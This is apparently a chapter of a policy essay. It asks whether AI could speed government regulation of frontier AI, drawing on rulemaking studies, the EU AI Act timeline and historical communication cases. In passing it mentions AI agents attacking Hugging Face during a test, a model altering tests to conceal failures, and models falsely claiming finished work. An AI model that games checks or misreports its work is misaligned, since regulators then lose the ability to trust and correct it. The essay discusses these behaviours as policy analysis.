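The reply fails completely for dangers that arise inside a laboratory, because the developer is the first user of its model. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it. By Anthropic's own ratings, the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from almost none to a quarter in less time than the Department for Work and Pensions took to publish its trial results. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test at OpenAI, so they could do damage before any customer had adopted them.

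To deal with that kind of danger, a government needs perhaps a few dozen people with current models, secure computers and a legal right to inspect the laboratories, rather than 20,000 licences. It could exempt this unit from most of the budget and approval delays without first reforming how every ministry buys software.

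## The pacing problem in law and what AI drafting could change

A few dozen inspectors equipped with current AI models still need a statute that lets them into a laboratory and rules to enforce once inside. Law usually changes more slowly than the technology it governs, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. The speed premise holds for law only if AI can shorten the steps that cause this delay. In the hypothetical 24-month response, drafting took three months, while consultation and authorisation took twelve.

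David Collingridge described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The business writer Larry Downes later wrote that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. A 2011 essay collection published by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert attributes the pacing problem both to the many legal frameworks written as if technology stood still and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower to adjust.

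Continuity helps with the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, predicting a technology's effects early, because a weaker model often shows what a stronger one will do. It doesn't help with the second half, changing the technology once it is widely used, and if companies build each new model into their products within weeks, the technology becomes entrenched sooner.

### Late, outdated or missing

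People complain that "the law hasn't kept up" in three different situations. A law may be late, meaning officials are working on it but it doesn't yet protect anyone. It may be in force but outdated, because lawmakers wrote it for an earlier technology. Or it may be missing because the people who could pass it have decided not to.

Faster drafting could help when laws arrive late. AI could also search thousands of pages of existing rules for outdated ones, though the Regulatory Review's *Robots Reviewing Agency Rules* (2021) summarises a warning from the law professor Catherine Sharkey that this could make the government somewhat less transparent and accountable. AI can do very little when legislators choose not to pass a law. Britain's AISI, for example, still lacks the power to require tests, although a statute granting it might run to only a few pages.

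AI can also help governments remove rules. According to ProPublica, a leaked presentation from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. Because AI can speed up deregulation as much as rulemaking, better drafting tools don't by themselves help the law keep up with the technology.

### How long rules take

In the United States, agencies write most binding rules. They usually publish a draft for public comment before issuing the final version, a process called notice and comment. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant drafts from most agencies.

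*Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined 16 rules on matters such as health, safety and finance. They took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. The sample was small and not representative. The agencies also had little data on how much time and labour each requirement took, so GAO couldn't say which steps caused the delay.

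An earlier GAO audit covered 76 significant rules at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). AIN's *GAO* (2007), a trade-press account of that audit, reports that the agency generally took about 2.5 years to complete a rule and that six rules took ten years or longer. The FAA reformed its process in 1998 to speed it up, but over the next three years the median times for both the proposed-rule and final-rule phases rose, even though the agency published fewer rules.

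Other counts give shorter or longer times, partly because they cover different rules and measure from different starting points. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 13 months, but that includes about 22 rules that agencies issued almost instantly. The median rule from the agency that runs Medicare takes just over a year. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, issued only four rules in the period, and they took a decade on average. OSHA expects strong opposition from industry and proceeds very deliberately.

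The advocacy group Public Citizen found that an economically significant rule takes about 2.5 years on average, counting from its first appearance on the government's agenda, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* adds that such rules took 4.4 years if the agency first published an advance notice asking for early feedback, twice as long as rules without that step. Legal Planet points out that the notice may not cause the delay, since agencies may use it mainly for rules that are already complicated or contentious.

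### Whether procedure is to blame

Many American legal scholars think rulemaking "ossified" from the mid-1970s because courts, presidents and Congress kept adding requirements. If they are right, AI could help a great deal, because many of those requirements produce paperwork.

Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, examined this claim using the rules that the Department of the Interior proposed and issued through notice and comment from 1950 to 1990. They compared the years up to 1975 with the supposedly ossified years after that, and found that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem was mixed at best. Agencies could still issue historically large numbers of rules, and relatively quickly.

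Yackee and Yackee's earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It suggested that procedural constraints might even speed rules up, although the effect could shrink or reverse as a proposal aged. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, lists older research with similar findings, including a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

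The law professor Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that the Yackees used the wrong standard. He would let experts in each agency's work judge how long is too long, and a great many of them say that ossification causes serious problems. The Yackees' averages may also hide the rules that matter most. An agency that quickly issues hundreds of routine rules about hunting seasons can still take ten years over one that a powerful industry opposes. Counts of proposed rules also leave out those that officials never proposed because they expected a fight.

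A rule on frontier AI would probably be contested. Its opponents would have money and good lawyers, so OSHA's ten years may be a better guide than Medicare's one year. Both sides of this debate allow that conflict may cause much of the delay on contested rules. Public Citizen, which wants more regulation, says the largest obstacle for agencies is corporate and political opposition to finishing rules. AI could reduce the paperwork that opponents use to delay a rule, but they would still oppose it.

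### The AI Act, stage by stage

The European Union's AI Act is the most useful case because it regulates AI and its dates are public. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

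| Stage | Dates | Months | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper to proposal | Feb 2020 – Apr 2021 | 14 | Consultation, analysis, drafting |
| Proposal to the member governments' position | Apr 2021 – Dec 2022 | 19.5 | Bargaining |
| To the European Parliament's position | Dec 2022 – Jun 2023 | 6 | Bargaining |
| Negotiations to political agreement | Jun – Dec 2023 | 6 | Bargaining |
| Agreement to entry into force | Dec 2023 – Aug 2024 | 8 | Final drafting, legal checks, translation, votes |
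| Original preparation time for high-risk duties | Aug 2024 – Aug 2026 | 24 | Writing standards and guidance, companies preparing |
| Postponement | Aug 2026 – Dec 2027 | 16 | More of the same |

The labels are rough because every stage mixed several activities. Drafting took 22 of about 93 months if all of the first and fifth stages count as drafting, which is generous. Bargaining took 31.5 months, and preparation and postponement will take 40. If AI made the drafting stages ten times faster, it would save about 20 months, but the whole process would still take more than six years.

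Optimists could fairly answer that bargaining also involves a lot of text. Members of the European Parliament tabled more than 3,000 amendments, and AI could have grouped the overlapping ones in an afternoon. The postponement was also partly a drafting problem, because the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. But the committees that write those standards include companies with different interests. Some governments and firms also wanted the delay, so part of it was deliberate, as with the laws that are missing by choice.

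The Act also began to go out of date before it was finished. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mostly by what people used them for, which doesn't suit a model that people use for almost anything. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, which became one of the hardest parts of the final negotiations. If the EU had passed the proposal within a year, the law would have lacked the part that now lets the Commission inspect frontier models. Faster lawmaking would probably also have meant an earlier amendment, but that would have needed another round of bargaining.

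The first high-risk duties begin 79 months after the proposal. Even at the slowest of METR's rates, task horizons double about 12 times in that period.

### Drafts in twenty minutes

The most ambitious known plan for AI drafting in the United States is at the Department of Transportation, whose rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, based on internal records and interviews with six staff members, that the department planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. According to meeting notes, its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said, "We want good enough." He wanted a rule to go from idea to a draft ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in 30 days, reasoning that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft.

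At a demonstration for more than 100 employees, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He asked the audience for a topic, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One attendee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself. The department had already used AI to draft an FAA rule, which was unpublished at the time. There is no public measure of how accurate the AI drafts are.

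The plan could save a lot of time if it worked. Suppose an FAA rule takes 30 months, and half of that passes before the draft reaches OIRA. (The half is a guess, because agencies keep so little data.) Cutting those 15 months to one would bring the total to 16. With a four-month doubling time, the rule would be four doublings late instead of seven and a half.

But the 30 days would have to include the analysis behind the rule and a careful check of the draft, and the department has fewer people left to do the checking. It had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, after President Trump returned to office. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, argues that the amount of AI output an agency uses should depend on how much its staff can review. He thinks agencies shouldn't use output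 that staff could check only by redoing the research. For example, a lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision, but to check an AI's claim that the rule fits every relevant decision, she would have to do the research again.

A bad draft can lose more time than it saves, because American courts can strike down a rule if the agency didn't reason properly or failed to answer significant comments. Suppose a quickly drafted rule takes 16 months, and if the agency loses in court, it has to start again the slow way, which takes 30 months. Even ignoring litigation time, the fast route is slower on average once the chance of losing exceeds 14/30, or about 47%. Losing that often would be a disaster for an agency, so the fast route probably does save time on average. A contested safety rule might still do badly, because opponents would use AI to search a careless draft for errors.

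Judges have begun to look at how agencies use AI. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) describes an opinion that blocked the cancellation of humanities grants. The judge criticised DOGE for using ChatGPT in deciding which grants to cut. She also found the cancellations unconstitutional and said DOGE officials had no authority to direct them, so the case doesn't show that AI use alone would invalidate a decision. The case also concerned grants rather than rulemaking. On rulemaking, Newhouse's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports mounting concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

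Faster drafts also have to pass through procedures that change with elections. In a rule that took effect in May 2026, the Department of Transportation (2026) reinstated reforms to how it issues rules and guidance and brings enforcement actions. It had repealed the same reforms in April 2021.

The United Arab Emirates has gone further than any American agency. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to help write new laws and amend existing ones, drawing on a database of legislation and court rulings. The government expected this to make lawmaking 70% faster. That is more believable there than in Brussels, because the country's elected representatives have only an advisory role and laws require much less bargaining. For the same reason, the plan is weak evidence of what AI would do for a parliament. No independent test of the quality of the drafts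 seems to be public.

### Sorting what the public says

The best evidence of accuracy is for tools that analyse consultation responses. Consult, built by the British government's Incubator for AI, generates a list of themes for each question in a public consultation and assigns every response to the themes it fits. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew about 2,000 responses.

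The tests use the F1 score, which measures how well two sets of labels agree, from 0 to 1. If reviewers attach 100 labels to a batch of responses, the tool attaches 110, and 80 of them match, the score is 2 × 80 / (100 + 110), or 0.76. Consult scored the same in Scotland. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and that the remaining differences had a negligible effect on which themes ranked highest. For a later consultation about the water industry, the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports scores of 0.79 and 0.82. Two human reviewers scored 0.74 when compared with each other.

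These results are good, but there are reasons for caution. The team that built the tool also evaluated it. In Scotland, reviewers corrected the tool's labels, which is easier to do carelessly than labelling from scratch. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives a median review time of 23 seconds, so some of the reviewers' agreement with the tool may be automation bias. The F1 score also rewards getting the common themes right. If one engineer among 2,000 people points out that a proposed AI test would miss the most dangerous models, a tool could leave her comment out and its score would barely fall. Ascher suggests that agencies could run such tools on comments from past rulemakings and compare the results with what staff found at the time.

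Consult probably saves more money than time. Britain runs about 500 consultations a year at an estimated cost of £20 million, or £40,000 each, and early testing suggested that the tool would do the analysis 400 times more cheaply. But the tool had sorted the responses to the Scottish consultation by 20 March 2025, the date of the evaluation, and in May the UK government said the official response would come out before the end of June. Three months is not an unreasonable time for ministers and officials to decide what to do, but faster sorting would not have shortened it.

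AI reduces the work of writing comments as well as reading them. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for Public Citizen, describes how Southern California's main air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. Reading them at two minutes each would take one official about 670 hours, or 17 working weeks. At Consult's rate of 23 seconds each, it would take about 128 hours, and a tool working alone would need almost no time.

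AI can handle the extra reading it creates, but it is much worse at determining whether 20,000 objections come from 20,000 residents or from one company. The authority's board might have rejected the plan anyway, but if the comments swayed any votes, they distorted the decision rather than just adding to a backlog. Agencies could ask commenters to prove who they are, which would deter some bots but also some real people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Public Citizen opposes fraudulent comments but doesn't want to stop people from using AI to polish their own.

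Developers facing a safety rule could pay for far better comments than these. Each might raise a different technical objection that the agency must legally consider. An AI tool could draft the replies, but staff would still have to judge which objections were right.

### Compliance by machine

If drafting and reading aren't the main delays, changing how rules work might help more. One possibility is automated compliance, in which AI does the work of following a rule. Under the rule from the altered-test example, a developer's agents could run the required tests for concealed failures on every new version of a model and send the results to the regulator the same day.

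Automated compliance would shorten enforcement, which takes three of the 3.6 months in the worked example when lawmakers have agreed the rule in advance. If it cut enforcement to one month, the response would take 1.6 months, less than half the doubling time even if capability doubled every four months. Lower compliance costs might also weaken opposition to a rule, and overcoming opposition seems to be the slowest part of the process. A small company has less reason to lobby against a duty it can meet with an afternoon of computing.

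The main objection is that the company's own AI would be reporting on the company. Current models sometimes claim to have finished work they haven't done, and a developer could instruct its agents to read every duty as narrowly as possible. Regulators would need to repeat some of the tests themselves. Lawmakers might also favor duties that a machine can easily check, such as testing a model before release, over duties that are hard to verify but may matter more, such as taking reasonable care.

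### Rules that adjust themselves

Lawmakers can also write a rule so that parts of it can change without a new law, as the AI Act does in places. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can change that number through a "delegated act". The Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Even counting the time to prepare a delegated act, this is far quicker than the 39 months the original law took after it was proposed.

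A rule could go further and tie the number to a published index, as many countries tie pensions to inflation, so that no official would have to act. But AI capability is harder to measure than inflation and easier for one firm to move. Training compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do as developers get more out of each operation and use more compute after training. If the chosen measure stops tracking the danger, an automatic rule keeps adjusting to the wrong thing, and companies that benefit from the error will defend it. The delegated act avoids some of this because people review each change, but that adds a few months. Neither method can add a duty that nobody thought of when the law passed, such as one for agents that find each other and cooperate.

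### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more radical change called regulatory markets. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve those outcomes. AI companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find the cheapest ways to meet the government's targets, and a regulator that missed them would lose its licence.

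Private regulation addresses several causes of delay. A private regulator could change its tests in a week, without notice and comment. It could pay engineers what AI companies pay, which federal agencies can't, and build its own AI tools without waiting for procurement. The government would only have to set targets and supervise perhaps a dozen regulators.

The danger is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and many with top ratings later failed. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would watch the regulators and could take away their licences. That works only if officials can tell a lenient regulator from an efficient one, which takes some of the expertise the scheme was supposed to let them do without.

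Outcomes are also hard to measure for the worst dangers. A government can count crashes by self-driving cars and withdraw a licence when there are too many, but it can't set an acceptable rate of AI systems escaping human control and wait to see who exceeds it. For such risks it would have to judge regulators by their methods, which is close to ordinary regulation. The market might also be very small, since AI companies have so far named only a handful of outside evaluators.

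A regulatory market would need a statute to create licences for private regulators and require companies to buy their services. Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors would bargain over that statute as hard as they would over any other rule. If it took as long as the AI Act did from proposal to entry into force, and AI capability doubled every four months, capability would double nearly ten times before the first private regulator got its licence.

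## Whether earlier information technologies sped up government decisions

Bargaining over a statute consists mostly of sending messages and waiting for answers, and governments have adopted faster ways to send messages several times since the 1840s. If AI is going to shorten the slow steps of a government's response, those earlier changes should give some idea of how. In each case it matters whether information moved faster, whether decisions came sooner, and whether the decisions were better.

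### The telegraph in two crises

On 8 November 1861, during the American Civil War, a Union warship stopped the British mail steamer Trent and seized two Confederate envoys. Britain demanded their release and prepared for war. Both countries had telegraph lines on land, but the first Atlantic cable had failed within weeks of opening in 1858 and no lasting one existed until 1866, so messages between London and Washington had to cross the ocean by ship. In the summer of 1914, by contrast, the capitals of Europe could reach one another by telegraph within hours.

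| | Trent affair, 1861 | July crisis, 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Provocation | 8 November: seizure of the envoys | 28 June: assassination of the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne |
| News reaches the offended government | 27 November | 28 June |
| That government sends its demand | 1 December, 4 days later | 23 July, 25 days later |
| Time allowed for an answer | 7 days from formal delivery on 23 December | 48 hours |
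| Outcome | 26 December: Lincoln's cabinet agrees to free the envoys | 4 August: Britain enters a general European war |
| Days from provocation to outcome | 48 | 37 |

The telegraph did not speed up Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia in 1914. The government sent it 25 days after the assassination of Franz Ferdinand, partly because the Hungarian prime minister needed persuading and partly because ministers wanted the French president to finish a visit to Russia first. Events then moved very quickly, and Britain entered the war twelve days after the ultimatum.

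In *Under the Wire* (2003), a study of how the telegraph changed diplomacy, the historian David Nickles argues that faster disputes encouraged statesmen to make more emotional decisions, and that public opinion often pushed towards war when a crisis unfolded more quickly. The Trent affair fits this argument well, because Lincoln's government had weeks to reflect that it couldn't risk a second war before it had to answer the British demand.

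But two crises can't settle the question. In 1914 the great powers also had alliances and mobilisation timetables that rewarded whoever moved first, and some leaders were willing to have a war. A fast channel also didn't help when an official held a message back. On 28 July the German emperor decided that Serbia's reply had removed the reason for war and suggested that Austria-Hungary halt in Belgrade. His chancellor didn't pass the idea to Vienna until late that evening, after Austria-Hungary had declared war that morning.

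Slow messages can help cause a war. In June 1812 the British government announced that it would lift trade restrictions that were among America's main grievances. Congress declared war two days later, weeks before the news could arrive.

### Eleven and a half hours from Moscow

On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that Soviet ships would carry no weapons to Cuba if the United States promised not to invade it. The State Department's copy, reprinted in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), records when the letter reached each office. The table converts these times to Washington time and adds Kennedy's reply.

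| Washington time | Event | Hours since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October, 9:43 a.m. | A messenger brings the letter to the US embassy in Moscow | |
| 26 October, noon | Time on the embassy's telegram containing the translation | 2.3 |
| 26 October, 9:15 p.m. | The State Department passes the letter to the White House | 9.3 |
| 27 October, 8:05 p.m. | Kennedy's reply goes out | 22.8 |

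An electrical signal travels from Moscow to Washington almost instantly. The eleven and a half hours were spent translating the letter, sending it and handling it at both ends, and probably encrypting it. Governments encrypted telegrams because others could intercept them, as Britain did in 1917 with the Zimmermann telegram, Germany's offer of an alliance with Mexico. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* reports that messages in the crisis could take up to 12 hours, so this delay wasn't unusual.

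Instant delivery would have removed about a third of the 34 hours between the arrival of Khrushchev's first letter at the embassy and Kennedy's reply. The rest was mostly deliberation, and there was more to deliberate about on 27 October, when a second, tougher message arrived from Khrushchev and a Soviet missile shot down an American plane over Cuba.

By 28 October the leaders had found a faster channel in broadcast radio, which meant negotiating in public. Khrushchev announced on Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy wrote back that he was "replying at once" although the official text had not yet reached him (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962). Even so, the White House did not release his reply until about seven and a half hours after the broadcast began.

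The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened on 30 August 1963. It was a telex link, which sent typed messages, and DW's *Ukraine war* notes that this technology was already old-fashioned. The equipment had been available before the Cuban missile crisis, but Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60* reports that when an American presidential task force recommended a hotline in 1961, neither the military nor the State Department approved. After the crisis, the two governments took nearly eight months to sign an agreement and then only ten weeks to get the link running.

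The agreement also changed who handled the messages, requiring each government to ensure prompt delivery to its own leader, according to the text in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963). This requirement mattered at least as much as the machines, because Khrushchev's letter had spent most of its delivery time in offices. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* explains that the link was for crises that moved too fast for normal consultation.

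It is hard to tell whether the hotline has led to better decisions. Leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, but nobody can say how that crisis would have gone without it. In *Nuclear Hotlines* (2021), Steven Miller, a scholar of international security, calls hotlines an insurance policy worth having but also points out that states can use them to make threats.

### Two thousand messages a day

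Chile tried something closer to what AI optimists have in mind. By the end of 1971, Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, and it needed a way to manage them. The British management theorist Stafford Beer designed a system for this, later called Cybersyn. According to the historian Eden Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, telex machines would send factory data daily to a single mainframe computer, whose software would pick out problems for officials in a control room. Beer wanted a government in which "competent information is free to act", so that officials who learned of a problem could deal with it without waiting for the bureaucracy.

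In October 1972 truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. Beer estimated that the telex network carried 2,000 messages a day during the strike. Officials used the messages to find open roads, track trucks, and send fuel and raw materials where they were most needed. Americas Quarterly reports that officials guided 200 trucks into Santiago while 50,000 blockaded its streets. Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive.

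It clearly sped up small, repeated decisions about where to send a truck. Its effect on the economy is less certain. In *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, Edwards (2026) used monthly data on twenty sectors and a model of how the strike should have affected each. Output fell by roughly 9% overall, but four sectors the government had prioritized outperformed the model's predictions by an average of 17 index points. When Edwards assigned the priority label at random, about one assignment in ten produced a gap between priority and other sectors at least as large as the real one, so the result could be due to chance.

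The protection was concentrated in sectors with state ownership, simple supply chains and help from the army. Edwards found none in food and beverages, where coordination was most needed. Because he compared sectors by priority, not by telex use, some of the protection may have come from the army rather than the telex.

A sceptical set of notes, also called *Project Cybersyn*, argues that telegrams would have worked just as well and that the response to the strike apparently didn't use the software or the control room. The strike ended in November, after Allende brought military commanders into his cabinet. A faster network could have done little to replace that political bargain.

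### Computers in police departments

The cases so far rely mainly on historians' judgement. Police departments offer better evidence because thousands of them bought computers at different times and nearly all report crimes and arrests in a standard form. In *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector*, Garicano and Heaton (2007) used a survey of American departments from 1987 to 2003, with about 3,000 in each round. They scored each department on how many of nine tasks, such as dispatch or tracking warrants, it did by computer. The average score rose from 0.11 to 0.64.

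Garicano and Heaton's main measure of success was the clearance rate, the number of crimes that led to an arrest divided by the number reported. More computerised departments had higher clearance rates, but the difference disappeared when Garicano and Heaton compared each department with its own past. They found no sign of a delayed benefit three years later either. But a department that went from computerising none of the nine tasks to computerising all of them became roughly 6% to 9% larger, wrote more policies, employed a larger share of technical support staff, and gave new officers at least 100 more hours of training.

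Offence reports rose by about 10% in police departments that kept records by computer, which made those departments look worse. The increase appeared in crimes that often go unreported, such as larceny, but not in homicide or car theft, which people nearly always report. Better recording probably explains it. Regulators who start using AI to log incidents will probably see a similar rise, and may have trouble telling whether incidents have become more common or are just being recorded more often.

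One group of police departments did benefit. In 1994 New York's police introduced Compstat, which combined up-to-date crime maps with regular meetings where commanders had to explain what they were doing about the patterns. Garicano and Heaton looked for departments with a similar package: computer analysis of crime, a problem-solving approach, feedback on results, officers assigned by area, and better-educated recruits. These departments' clearance rates were 2.2 percentage points higher, about a tenth more than the average of 22%. None of the five practices had much effect on its own.

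Garicano and Heaton call this result only suggestive. The survey didn't cover most of these practices until 1997, so they had to compare departments with one another, and a department that adopts the whole package may simply be better run. They also didn't measure how quickly officers made decisions. Still, the finding suggests that a regulator that gives every employee an AI licence but doesn't change how it works could end up with more staff, more training and the same results. A later RAND report on police technology recommends collecting data on how departments use their systems, not just on what they buy.

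### Comments by computer

In 1998 the US Department of Transportation put its rulemaking files into an electronic docket, where people could read proposed rules and file comments online. *Information technology and public commenting on agency regulations* (Balla and Daniels, 2007) compared two large sets of the department's rules, from before and after the launch, and found that the number and pattern of comments had hardly changed, although many researchers had expected many more comments. The two sets contained different rules, so other changes could have hidden a modest effect, but a dramatic one would have been hard to miss. In 2006 the law professor Cary Coglianese had also found little sign of a revolution.

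By 2011, it had become easier to send a comment on a proposed rule, but no easier to write a useful one. Cynthia Farina, who ran a Cornell project to involve more people in rulemaking, thought many didn't understand what it was or how it worked. She told Route Fifty (*Will e-rulemaking catch on?*, 2011) that the documents were long and full of jargon, and that the system was "almost impenetrable".

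Neither finding shows that rules came out sooner, and there is some reason to doubt that they did. The Federal Aviation Administration, part of the same department, took longer to make rules after 1998, even with the docket. In 2000, senators' questions to GAO about information technology in rulemaking concerned public participation. The law also still required agencies to go through the same steps.

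### Where the saved time went

In every one of these cases information moved faster or became easier to send, but the time saved could easily be lost, because people tend to send more messages when sending them is easier. Suppose a foreign ministry has one adviser, who needs an hour to deal with each dispatch and works 40 hours a week. While dispatches come by ship, 40 arrive a week and she keeps up. A telegraph line delivers them two weeks sooner, but now 120 arrive a week. After five weeks she has 400 unread dispatches, so a new one waits ten weeks and is answered later than it would have been when dispatches came by ship.

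Fast channels also tempt leaders to decide more things themselves, since an ambassador who can ask for instructions has less excuse for acting alone. Historians disagree about how far this went. According to a Publishers Weekly review of Nickles's *Under the Wire*, he concluded that diplomats did not always lose their autonomy to the telegraph. When decisions are centralized, problems wait for the attention of a few people. That may be tolerable in a single crisis between two governments, but it would be much worse if several dangerous AI systems appeared in the same month. Compstat partly decentralized decisions by giving district commanders both the data and the responsibility for acting on it.

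The loss of time to think is easier to prevent. In 1861 messages crossed the Atlantic by ship, which imposed a delay neither side had chosen. After the telegraph removed that delay, governments could still have agreed to give one another as much time, but Austria-Hungary gave Serbia only 48 hours to answer its 1914 ultimatum. A rule agreed in advance could set a minimum time for an answer, though it would also delay the response when the danger is real.

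### Machines that do some of the thinking

The telegraph, the telex and the docket carried messages that people had to write and read. AI can also translate, compare, summarise and draft, which people still had to do themselves with the older technologies. This is the best reason to think that the history of those technologies is a poor guide to how much AI will speed up government decisions.

In the Cuban case, if reading and drafting took a third of the 22.8 hours before Kennedy's reply, AI that did this work ten times faster, combined with instant delivery, would have cut the 34.4 hours to about 16. The president and his advisers would have spent most of the remaining time arguing about which risks to accept.

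Some older evidence on automated analysis comes from Cybersyn, whose software, Cyberstride, used statistical forecasting to tell whether a change in a factory's output was the start of a trend or a passing anomaly. A temporary version was producing results by March 1972, four months after Beer arrived. The permanent version required researchers to study every nationalised enterprise and decide what to measure, and Chile had not completed the system by the coup of 1973. Cybersyn's failure in the strike is therefore weak evidence about whether officials would have acted on good automated analysis. Modern AI might also need much less preparatory work.

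Fernando Flores, the official who had invited Beer, drew a gloomier lesson. He still thought Cybersyn useful, but he came to see that even a finished system couldn't deal with runaway inflation, a lack of foreign credit or the threat of violence. The government already knew about those problems but lacked the power to solve them.

The police data give less support to the idea that AI will be different. Computerised crime analysis was one of the five practices in Garicano and Heaton's package, and on its own it had no measurable effect on clearance rates. The software of the 1990s was far cruder than today's models, and a better tool might have found patterns that officers couldn't ignore, but someone would still have had to move the patrols.

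AI may change electronic rulemaking more than the docket did, because it addresses the obstacle Farina described. It could explain a proposed rule to residents in plain language and help them write useful objections. It can also generate objections that no particular person wrote, as Southern California's air pollution authority found when it received 20,000 of them, and then help officials sort them. AI might therefore make decisions better informed without making them faster.

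Resolving disagreements would have been harder to speed up. American officials spent 1961 to 1963 getting permission for a machine they already had, and a better memo might or might not have persuaded the State Department a few months earlier. The 16 hours left in the Cuban example would be just as hard to shorten, because cutting them much further would have required Kennedy to let a machine choose some of the terms he offered Khrushchev.

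## What may rightfully be delegated to AI in a crisis

The authority premise is that people may rightfully act on what AI tools produce. Whether this is true depends partly on how much of the decision they hand over. If Kennedy had let a machine choose the terms he offered Khrushchev in the Cuban Missile Crisis, his reply might have gone out hours earlier. But it was Kennedy whom Americans had elected, and whom Congress and the voters could hold accountable for the offer.

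Legitimacy is what gives a public decision a rightful claim to obedience. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher sorts theories of legitimacy into three groups. Pure instrumentalists judge a procedure only by its results. Pure proceduralists judge it by how the decision is made, for instance whether the people affected can understand it and contribute to it. Danaher holds the third, mixed view, because judging only by results could justify abusing a witness to get a more accurate verdict, and judging only by procedure could justify a disastrous decision because everyone had a respectful hearing.

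In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Seth Lazar argues that people can use power for good ends and follow fair rules, yet still have no right to hold it. Even the subjects of a wise and benign dictator have good reason to overthrow him. In a democracy, the right to govern comes from a kind of collective consent, in which voters choose representatives, who pass statutes that give officials their powers. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) adds that someone must bear responsibility for a decision, and that people must be able to contest it before a human authority. Logging and auditing an algorithm doesn't let people vote it out of office or make it answer for a mistake.

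A legitimate decision needs consent or participation, a fair procedure that someone can explain, and good results. Better AI can improve the results and sometimes the procedure, but it doesn't by itself create consent.

### From gathering facts to enforcing

The table ranks what officials might hand over, using the model that altered a test.

| What AI does | Example | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
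| Gathers facts | Searches the developer's logs for other altered tests | Decide what to look for and what the findings mean |
| Recommends | Advises the regulator to halt the training run | Weigh the advice and choose |
| Drafts | Writes the order that halts the run | Edit it and sign it |
| Decides | Issues the order itself | Override it, if they can do so in time |
| Enforces | Switches off the chips | Repair the damage if it was a mistake |

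Danaher borrows a distinction from the debate about military drones. People are "in the loop" if nothing happens without their command, "on the loop" if the system acts alone but they can override it, and "out of the loop" if they can't. In the first three rows, an official is in the loop. Once AI decides, she is on the loop only if she can step in before the order takes effect.

The ranking can mislead, because it measures formal power. An AI that summarises 20,000 public comments is only gathering facts, but it influences which objections a minister hears. An AI that pauses one computing job for an hour may do less harm than one whose slanted summary persuades a government to ban a technology. The stakes of a task, and whether anyone can undo its effects, matter as much as its place in the ranking.

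### Danaher's warehouse

"Algocracy" is Danaher's word for a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what the people in the system can do. In his example, an Amazon warehouse, software assigns each item to whatever shelf space is free, so very different products sit side by side. Workers understand that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software's directions.

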